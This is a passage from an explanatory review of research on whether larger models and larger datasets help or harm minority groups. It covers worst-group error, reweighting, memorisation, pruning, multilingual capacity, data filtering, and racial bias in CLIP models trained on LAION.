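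The bottom row matters a great deal for Claim 1. With ordinary training, the worst group did badly at every model size, so extra parameters could not make its results much worse. They did harm only where developers had used reweighting to protect the minority, and the harm was the loss of that protection.

To find the cause of the harm, Sagawa and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 3,000 points, 90% of them from the majority. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious feature with random noise, an overparameterised model did best, which is strong evidence that the spurious feature caused the harm.

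The harm needed two conditions. First, the majority had to be large enough. When the groups were the same size, the result reversed, and overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than every small model. Second, the spurious feature had to be informative enough compared with the true one. They measured this as

r = σ²(core) / σ²(spurious)

where each σ² is the amount of noise in a feature and "core" means the feature that really determines the label. A higher r means that the spurious feature is the cleaner signal. Small models did better than large ones only when r was at least 1.

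Both conditions make sense in the ten-photograph example. If the gender rule were wrong for five people instead of one, a model using it would have to memorise five people, compared with only three under the hair rule. If better lighting made the hair cue right for everybody, a model using the hair rule would have nobody to memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. With a majority of at least 99.95% and a much cleaner spurious feature, a sufficiently large classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small reweighted one can get less than a quarter wrong. This happens because the amount a classifier must memorize grows with the number of minority examples if it relies on the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on the core feature. The proof doesn't cover neural networks such as the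 one they trained on CelebA, so for those the explanation is a hypothesis that fits the pattern. They add that a model might prefer a spurious feature for other reasons, such as its simplicity.

### Why removing data worked better than adding weight

Giving minority examples more weight helps small models. It stops helping when a model can fit every training example, because an example with no error adds nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. For linear classifiers that can separate the training examples perfectly, reweighted and ordinary training end at exactly the same solution. The table is consistent with this, since the large reweighted models did roughly as badly on Waterbirds as models with ordinary training.

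Subsampling, which discards majority examples until the groups are the same size, changes which rule needs the least memorising. In a larger version of the example, 100 photographs show 90 people in the majority and 10 in the minority, and the hair cue is wrong for 30% of each group. The gender rule leaves 10 people to memorise and the hair rule leaves 30, so a large model tends to learn the gender rule. After subsampling, each group has 10 people, and the gender rule still leaves 10 to memorise but the hair rule leaves only 6.

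On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data. An overparameterised model trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, much lower than the 25.6% of the best small reweighted model, with almost the same average error (11.1% against 11.3%). With subsampled data, making the model larger reduced both the average and the worst-group error. However, the 11.1% average error was well above the 4.6% from ordinary training on all the data.

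Another approach is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average training loss on group g. It has the same weakness as reweighting, because in a model that fits every example, all the groups have a training loss near zero and there is no worst group to work on. Earlier work by Sagawa and others found that group DRO helps large networks when combined with strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that stops the model from fitting everything.

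Regularisation also helped the reweighted models in the 2020 experiments, though it raised their average error. It didn't always remove the effect of size. On CelebA, a small model still had the best worst-group result, but on Waterbirds larger models now seemed to do better.

### What happens with ordinary training

Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all require group labels, which developers often lack, so Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of the language model BERT. Some models were pre-trained on a large general dataset, and others started from random parameters.

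Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. When Pham and colleagues trained models from scratch, size made almost no difference. With pre-training, larger models did steadily better on Waterbirds, where going from 18 layers to 152 cut the worst-group error by about 18%. They also did better on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its spurious feature is a negative word such as "never", which usually accompanies a contradiction. On CelebA, size made no clear difference even with pre-training.

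Even if larger models do no worse on minority groups, their accuracy on those groups can still be low. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI with ordinary training. For group DRO, they quote 84.6%, 88.3% and 77.7% from the earlier work. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ, but it suggests that training method can matter much more than model size for minority groups.

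The results of Pham and colleagues conflict less with those of Sagawa and colleagues than they first appear to. Both teams found poor results for large models and for small models with ordinary training. Only small models with reweighting did well, and Pham and colleagues didn't test those.

The teams also enlarged different parts of the model. In the earlier Waterbirds experiment, the image-processing network stayed the same, so extra parameters gave the classifier more ways to combine the same information. A larger pre-trained network may extract better information about the bird itself. That probably explains why size helped only with pre-training, though Pham and colleagues leave the question to future work.

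Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, give another reason to think that large models learn more about minorities than their errors suggest. A classifier's earlier layers build a description of the input, and its final layer turns that description into a label. They found that the descriptions separated the groups reasonably well and that much of the bias was in the final layer. To correct it, they either froze the earlier layers and retrained the last, for instance on subsampled data, or used a different cutoff for each group. With separate cutoffs, a man might need a lower score than a woman for the label "blond". After correction, larger models could do better on the worst group. Separate cutoffs require knowing each person's group when the model is in use, which may be impossible or illegal.

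The finding that size is harmless under ordinary training doesn't hold everywhere. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) took pre-trained models of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on each task. They balanced the classes, such as blond and not blond, without using labels for groups such as blond men. With the right balancing method, size generally helped, raising worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points in models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 in models that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse. The largest declines were on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women, Muslims or LGBT people.

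What counts as the right method depends on where the minority is. Discarding photographs of people who aren't blond leaves every blond man in CelebA and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to about 2.9%. Discarding landbirds from Waterbirds also discards some of the few landbirds on water, which hurts that group. Giving the smaller class more weight, or showing its examples more often, worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments and then failed badly as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfitted the few minority examples that they saw again and again. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse. (They describe the 2020 result as one about ordinary training, which is a mistake, since those models used reweighting.)

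Mathematical theory doesn't give a general answer either. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analysed two groups with the same mix of features but different relationships between features and outcome, as when the same symptoms indicate different risks in men and women. Increasing the size of a simplified neural network beyond the interpolation threshold, with ordinary training, always improved predictions for the minority, but increasing the size of a plain linear regression could make them worse.

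Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, studied a different simplified network and let some features vary only in the minority. The minority's error peaked at particular model sizes and then fell, so adding parameters could hurt or help depending on the model's starting size. In some cases the error levelled off above the majority's, and making the model larger would not close the gap. Their network is linear, and they warn that bias may arise differently in nonlinear networks.

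### Large pre-trained models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Researchers have more recently studied vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with captions from the web. These models can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with several possible captions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and choosing the closest.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It used ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, as well as CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars while both the background and a nearby object may mislead it. For example, a country car such as a pickup truck might appear on a city street beside a traffic light.

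| Test | Correlation between size and accuracy | Average change with a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all images | 0.68 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | −4.2 points |

The correlations cover all 194 models, which differ in many ways besides size. The last column is better evidence about the effect of size because it comes from 26 comparisons between models with the same design and training data. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

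That conclusion is stronger than their results support. Accuracy rose in 12 of the UrbanCars comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed level in one. Results also jumped around within a single series. One had accuracies of 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. The average loss comes entirely from the SigLIP models, a family trained on Google's own dataset, which lost about 15 points per comparison. The other 17 comparisons show an average gain of about 1.5 points. The safer reading is that size is an unreliable way to help the worst group. (The amount and quality of training data predicted the results better.)

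In their breakdown of UrbanCars, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when the background and object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Across the whole collection, larger size was therefore linked to better accuracy much more strongly on typical pictures than on the most unusual ones. This resembles the widening gaps between varieties of English that Held and colleagues found.

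*From What to How* (2025), another study of vision-language models, is more favourable to larger models. It looked for pictures that models wrongly place in a category because of a misleading cue, and tested four versions of CLIP, a widely used model. Larger versions were consistently better at telling these lookalikes from true members of the category. The largest also represented over 20% more distinct concepts than one of the smaller versions. But the lookalikes weren't a fixed minority group with its own error rate, so this is only indirect evidence about minorities.

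A medical example in the same study supports Menon and colleagues' idea of correcting the last step. A classifier built on a CLIP model for skin lesions had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers added red to the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then trained a new classifier on the same underlying model, varying the signal for redness at random so that it was no longer a useful cue. With the new classifier, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5 points instead of about 21.

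Removing shortcuts can also reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, on mixtures containing more and more kinds of misleading picture. The models improved on kinds of misleading picture they had not seen in training but got worse on pictures without a misleading cue. The loss is similar to the one from subsampling on CelebA. A shortcut gives the right answer most of the time, so a model that stops using it gets some easy cases wrong.

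### What carries over to generative models

A classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, so it can ignore the hair if gender predicts the label well enough. An image generator instead learns the probability of a picture given a description. It can't rely only on the easiest cue, because it has to produce the hair, the face and the background.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this makes generative models more robust. They trained an image generator on labelled pictures and used it as a classifier. To label a new picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they chose the label for which a language model gave the passage the highest probability. They trained all the models from scratch.

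| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but on CelebA an ordinary classifier with balanced classes did almost as well (68.9%), and on CivilComments the generative model's average accuracy was much lower (79.8% against 90.6%). Li and colleagues' results show that the shortcut problem is less severe when a model has to account for the whole input. But they compared kinds of model and did not isolate the effect of size, so their results can't show whether a larger generator would do better on minority groups.

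An image generator also has no single right answer when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are men, so a generator that had learned this dataset perfectly would draw a man about 6% of the time when asked for a blond person. A classifier that relies on the link between gender and hair colour makes errors, but a generator that reproduces the link is copying its data accurately. Whether 6% is acceptable depends on the data and the purpose of the generator. The classifier experiments can't show whether it is, and they don't imply that a larger generator would draw men less than 6% of the time.

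Language models are closer to classifiers, because they use the context to choose each next word. Suppose a story introduces a surgeon as a woman and later says "the surgeon picked up". The next word should be "her", but a model that relies on the occupation may choose "his". The occupation is a spurious feature, and the earlier sentence is the core feature. The basic mechanism could therefore occur in language models too.

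The part about memorising applies less well to language models. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while a trillion words of English take up roughly 6,000 gigabytes. A model that size is far too small to memorise that much text, so it can't handle minority groups by memorising every exception. Extra parameters might instead ease the capacity limits that Farnadi and colleagues describe, particularly for rare facts and languages.

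Developers also don't normally reweight social groups in a language model's main training run, so the closest classifier experiments are those with ordinary training. In those experiments, larger models usually did no worse on the minority and sometimes did better. The 2020 result is more relevant to fine-tuning. A large model trained repeatedly on a few thousand examples may well fit them all, and giving extra weight to examples from minority groups may then do little to protect those groups.

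## Are larger models better at learning rare cases?

In most experiments, larger models are better at learning rare cases. They recall more rare facts than small models and handle many languages at once better. When researchers remove parameters from a trained model, many of the new errors are on unusual examples. These results are the main evidence against Claim 1. There is less evidence that larger models also generalise from the rare examples they store.

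### Why rare cases take up room

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Feldman treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subtypes. The class "bird", for instance, covers many species seen from different angles and in different light. A few subtypes are common and a great many are rare, so a model may see only one training example of a subtype and have no general rule that gives the right label. It then has to memorise the label, in this sense:

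memorisation = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

Memorising has a broader meaning here than in the blond-hair example, where the model relied on details that helped with no other photograph. Memorising one photograph of a rare bird may also help the model with other photographs of the same species.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of birds. Among all birds, 100 uncommon species each account for 0.1%, and 50,000 freak cases, such as birds with odd plumage, each account for one in a million. About 37 of the uncommon species will appear exactly once in the training set, and so will about 50 of the freak cases. Assume the model gets all of these wrong unless it memorises them. Memorising the 37 species then adds 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on new photographs, while memorising the 50 freak cases adds only 0.005 because they almost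 never recur. But each of the 87 appears only once in training, so the model can't distinguish the useful examples from the rest. It has to memorise them all to gain the 3.7 points, and that takes capacity.

Feldman also calculates the loss of accuracy for two groups in one dataset, with 50,000 and 10,000 examples and 5,000 subtypes each. Capping memorisation at one half lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. The larger group's error grows more in proportion, however, because its best achievable error rate is 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for the smaller group.

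The theory is about memorisation in classifiers, not parameter count. Having too few parameters can limit memorisation, but so can regularisation and privacy protections. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is also unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

### What pruned models lose

Developers often prune a model, setting many of its parameters to zero so it runs on cheaper hardware. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning and checked whether each class's accuracy had shifted relative to overall accuracy.

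| Parameters removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, which could explain much of the figure for 30% pruning but not the later figures. Some of the flagged classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

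At 90% pruning, the pruned and unpruned models usually disagreed on about 10% of the test images. These images were hard even for the unpruned models, which got only about 40% of them right. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of such images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images. Pruning therefore removes, in part, the ability to fit bad labels, which is not worth preserving.

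Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested compressed models on photos of people, using the CelebA hair-colour task. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate (the share of non-blond people labelled blond) rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women. They link the larger rise for men to the scarcity of blond men in the training set.

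That explanation doesn't fit well, because false positives concern men who *aren't* blond, and CelebA has plenty of those. Applying the reported percentage changes to the original rates gives this:

| Type of error | Unpruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Other men labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Other women labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

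The model missed more blond men after pruning, but the increase was larger for blond women. This may be because the unpruned model already missed most blond men. Total error rose by about a quarter for both sexes, but the increase differed more by age, at 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. Pruning evidently harms some groups more than others, but the smallest group is not always harmed the most.

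Pruning a large model is also not the same as training a small one, but the number of parameters does seem to matter here. Quantisation, which keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely, produced a significant shift in only 119 ImageNet classes under the most aggressive method. It can still do other damage. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested compressed language models and found new bias on individual items that had shown none before, which average bias scores failed to reveal.

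### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured rarity directly. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and the answer, Florence. This measure is rough, because when they checked 300 questions with one matching document each, 33% of the documents answered the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

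The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000. People given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy.

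Size helped with rare facts too. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy closely followed

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(parameters)

so each tenfold increase in size added the same number of points. This is the opposite of what Claim 1 predicts, but the gains were small. By extending the line, Kandpal and colleagues estimate that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, a thousand times fewer.)

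Neither number is a reliable forecast. The BLOOM models span about two and a half orders of magnitude in size, and reaching 10¹⁸ parameters extends the trend by almost seven more. The extrapolation also depends on larger models having the same kind of training data and answering from memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave smaller models three relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, accuracy improved most on the rare questions.

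Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has improved average performance but failures on infrequent, specialised and cultural knowledge persist. They add that these failures "remain poorly characterized", which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap the newest models have closed.

A model that learns more from its text also learns more of the prejudice in it. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT models with 11 million to 110 million parameters. Among models trained on web text, the larger ones completed sentences about groups such as Muslims and gay people more negatively. Among those trained on Wikipedia, the larger ones linked occupations more closely to gender. But when the researchers fine-tuned the same models to detect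 toxic comments, the larger ones generally differed less between groups in how often they flagged harmless comments.

### Languages that share one model

A multilingual model has to fit all its languages into the same parameters, so it is a good test of whether groups compete for capacity. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) kept model size fixed while adding languages, and tested the results on XNLI, a multilingual version of the sentence-pair task in MultiNLI. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for low-resource languages (those with little training text), because the model could apply what it had learned from related languages. Beyond 15, results got worse for every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this decline the curse of multilinguality.

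They then widened the model as they added languages. The wider model with 30 languages matched the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 languages still lagged behind. They attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 word pieces shared by all the languages.

It would be natural to assume that the large languages crowd out the small ones. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, found almost the reverse. They trained over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages, and expressed the effect of adding text in other languages as a gain or loss of text in the language itself. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

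| Language being tested | 9-million-parameter model | 46-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens of its own | like gaining 12% | like gaining 33% |
| 1 billion tokens of its own | like losing 88% | like losing 63% |

Sharing a model helped the low-resource languages and hurt the high-resource ones, and the larger model was better for both. The benefit was modest in absolute terms, since 100 million tokens from similar languages helped about as much as a third of a million more tokens in the language itself. Extra parameters also did little without more text. When Chang and colleagues trained models on only a million tokens of a single language, small and large ones performed about equally well.

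Those models were tiny. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law that includes the number of languages:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss on one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling would remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so more languages require more parameters, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others. To serve four times as many languages at the same loss, a developer would need an estimated 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language.

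This makes the competition look easy to reduce, but the estimate assumes equal amounts of text from every language, and low-resource languages rarely have as much as others. Also, not every small language benefits from being trained with others. When Longpre and colleagues paired languages, Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

Newer experiments mostly suggest that capacity is the problem. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) trained models that read text as images, with a fixed amount of data per language. Adding languages lowered performance in the original four on all five benchmarks, but a larger model more than made up the loss on each. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested how well a model of fixed size could turn informal spellings into standard ones. Performance had fallen by about 40% at twelve languages, even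 though each added language brought more data.

The number of languages may not matter much in itself. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that performance in English stayed largely stable with up to 400 languages as long as the amount of English text stayed the same. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 takes no more extra room than going from 10 to 100. However, the proof concerns an ideal arrangement, and the same paper found that real models get worse as languages are added.

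### Memorising an example and generalising from it

Memorising is enough for a fact such as Dante's birthplace, but not for a dialect or a group of people, because the model will have to handle sentences and faces that were not in its training data.

Feldman's theory has a term for this difference. In its simplest form, the extra error of a model that fails to fit some of the subtypes it has seen once is at least

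λ · τ · (number of those subtypes it fails to fit)

where τ is the expected frequency of such a subtype and λ measures how far the model's prediction for one example carries over to the rest of the subtype. If λ is 1, learning one example amounts to learning the subtype. If it is 0, memorising brings no benefit on new examples. The large models that Sagawa and colleagues trained were probably close to the second case, since they fitted every blond man in the training set and still failed on most new ones.

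In other datasets λ is clearly above zero. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from the training sets of several image classifiers, including ones for ImageNet, and accuracy fell significantly. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the test image.

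A more demanding test for generative models is whether they can put a rare feature in a new setting. In *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025), researchers at the University of Edinburgh trained three kinds of image generator on simple pictures, such as coloured digits. In one dataset, every digit was red half the time and green half the time, while in the other, only one digit ever appeared in red. The researchers reasoned that a model that had learned colour as a separate feature should produce red versions of the other digits too. The models strongly tended to keep the rare feature tied to the class where they had seen it.

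The researchers illustrate the practical worry with Brugada syndrome, a heart disorder that doctors mostly find in adults but that can also occur in children. A generator that has only memorised the adult cases won't produce useful recordings of children with the disorder.

But the test is harsh, because a generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would never draw the other digits in red, and would fail. The threshold is also strict. With 1,000 samples, producing red 46% of the time instead of 50% would count as memorising. The researchers also compared kinds of model rather than sizes, so their results don't show whether extra parameters would help.

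Memorising rare examples may help a model generalise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare things it has memorised separately. A generator that had memorised a few pictures of Sikh men and a few of surgeons might then be able to draw a Sikh surgeon. A model too small to memorise either set of pictures could not combine them in this way.

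## Does more training data help every group?

More training data usually makes a model more accurate on minority groups if the mix of groups in the data stays the same. But larger datasets often have a different mix from smaller ones, and the model can then perform worse on some groups. Adding data also does little to reduce stereotypes.

Suppose a developer crawls the web for captioned pictures, and later crawls much more of it:

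| | Smaller crawl | Larger crawl |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Pictures of a minority group | 1 million | 6 million |
| Group's share of all pictures | 1% | 0.6% |
| Pictures of the group with hostile captions | 10,000 | 180,000 |
| Hostile share of the group's pictures | 1% | 3% |

The group now has six times as many pictures but a smaller share of the dataset, and hostile captions are three times as common among those pictures. A model trained on the larger crawl may well be better at recognising the group's food and clothing because it has more examples. It may also link the group more strongly with insults, because that link is stronger in the data. So Claim 2 could be false for accuracy but true for stereotyped association.

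### When the mixture stays the same

The cleanest test comes from Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion captioned pictures from the web and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion, so each group had roughly the same share of all three datasets. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, which meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset or one pass through the largest.

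Telugu, an Indian language, makes up 0.036% of the data. The smallest dataset has about 360,000 Telugu examples, each used 100 times in training, while the largest has 36 million, each used once. Telugu's share and the amount of training stay the same, and only the number of different examples changes.

The table gives error rates for the largest model, which has about 600 million parameters. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries, labeled with each household's income.

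| Task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Find the caption for a picture (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Recognise household items (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Recognise landmarks worldwide | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Guess where a picture comes from (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples made no significant difference on the standard tests, which mostly contain Western pictures, but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity. Low-resource languages gained more than high-resource ones, and this difference was greater in larger models. For accuracy, these results are close to the opposite of Claim 2.

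Most of the cultural gain, however, came from guessing where a picture was taken. The largest model gained at most 1.3 points on recognising household items and landmarks from the last tenfold increase in training data. Better location guessing is of little use to someone in Lagos who wants a model to recognise a stove.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the largest dataset reduced gaps in performance. On another test, GeoDE, the gap between regions did narrow at all three model sizes. But the gap between income groups on Dollar Street barely changed. In the largest model, it was 32.2 points with 1 billion examples and 32.1 with 100 billion.

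More data didn't reduce stereotyping either. Given random ImageNet pictures and the labels "male" and "female", the largest model matched 86.8% of the pictures to "male" when trained on the smallest dataset and 86.6% when trained on the largest. Links between gender and occupation also persisted. This is expected because a random sample has about the same proportion of male managers as the collection it comes from.

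How well a model learns a group's data seems to depend on both the group's share of the training data and the number of its examples. More Telugu examples helped while Telugu's share stayed fixed. When Wang and colleagues instead raised Telugu and six other low-resource languages to 1% of the data each, performance improved significantly in those languages and fell slightly in high-resource ones.

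### Gaps between regions

A group can gain from more data and still fall further behind. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko et al., 2023) tested 98 image models on Dollar Street and GeoDE, two datasets of household objects from around the world. On Dollar Street, models with better ImageNet scores were more accurate on pictures from both Europe and Africa, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe. The accuracy gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

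That tripling partly reflects a low starting point, because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. The older ResNet models are a fairer baseline, and their average gap on Dollar Street was 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, and a better ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap.

These comparisons mix many kinds of progress. When Richards and colleagues looked at training data separately, gaps widened on average as the amount of data grew, but the error bars were too large to establish a trend. As with the Nigerian English that Held and colleagues tested, the group that fell behind did not do worse in absolute terms.

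The choice of data made a clearer difference. DINOv2, a model with only 86 million parameters trained on curated data, had the smallest gap between Europe and Africa on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. Richards and colleagues also retrained only the final layer of an ImageNet model on Dollar Street pictures, and its regional gap on the Dollar Street test fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points.

### What filters remove

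Developers rarely train on all the data they collect, and many vision-language models have learned only from images with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this restriction by comparing models trained only on English image-caption pairs with models trained on pairs from around the world, with the captions translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion examples, so the models differed in their mix of data but not in the amount of training.

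Training on worldwide rather than English-only data lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 70.4% to 68.2%, but raised it on Dollar Street from 48.5% to 50.0% and on landmarks from 43.8% to 49.5%. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. It recognised only 29.9% of items from the poorest households, against 62.4% from the richest. Worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4. Dropping the English filter helped poor households more than a hundredfold increase in data did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although the two teams used different models.

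The worldwide data did not help every group. Accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe, and the data made little difference for Tamil and Swahili on a test built by native speakers of five languages. Translating the captions also mattered. When they were left in their original languages, accuracy on Dollar Street was 48.8%, barely above the English-only result, possibly because the test used English labels.

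Other filters are meant to improve quality, often by using an existing model to score how well each caption fits its picture and discarding the pairs with low scores. Wang and colleagues used CLIP in this way to select 5 billion English pairs. Models trained on the filtered data did better on Western tests but worse on cultural ones. A likely reason is that CLIP gives low scores to correct captions for things it hasn't learned to recognize. But a filter that the researchers trained on multilingual web data also reduced cultural diversity, so CLIP's gaps can't be the whole explanation.

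Text filters can do similar damage to minority dialects. If a developer keeps the pages that most resemble a chosen sample, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, a page in a minority dialect may get a low score because of its spelling and grammar, even if its content is good. If such pages make up 2% of a crawl, and the filter keeps 10% of them and 40% of all other pages, their share falls to about 0.5%. Crawling ten times as much of the web would give the model ten times as many dialect pages, but with the same filter their share would still be about 0.5%.

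Lists of banned words cause a different problem. The list used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus removed pages written by LGBTQ people. Such a list removes pages that contain an insult even when the group has reclaimed the word, as many gay people have with "queer", so the remaining text may be more hostile to the group. For example, 100 pages about a group might include 70 by its members and 30 by people who despise it. If the list removes 40 of the members' pages but only 10 of the hostile ones, because hostile writers mostly avoid the listed words, the hostile share rises from 30% to 40%.

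Those figures only illustrate the mechanism. A filter that caught mainly abuse would have the opposite effect, and using no filter also has drawbacks, as the LAION datasets show.

### Five times as much data from LAION

LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en are public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion web images with English captions. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the 2023 audit *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* found that the rate of hateful and stereotyping content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. Because that collection also has five times as many captions, it would contain about 5.6 times as much of this content in total.

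Some of the same researchers then tested what models learn from the two datasets. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has standardised photographs of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt. The people had identified their own race and gender from a short list. A CLIP model matched each face to the closest of eight descriptions. One was "a photo of a human being", four were of animals, and the other three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

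The table shows the percentage of faces that the models labelled "criminal", first after training on LAION-400M and then after training on LAION-2B. The two ViT-B designs have about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L has 428 million.

| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
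| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
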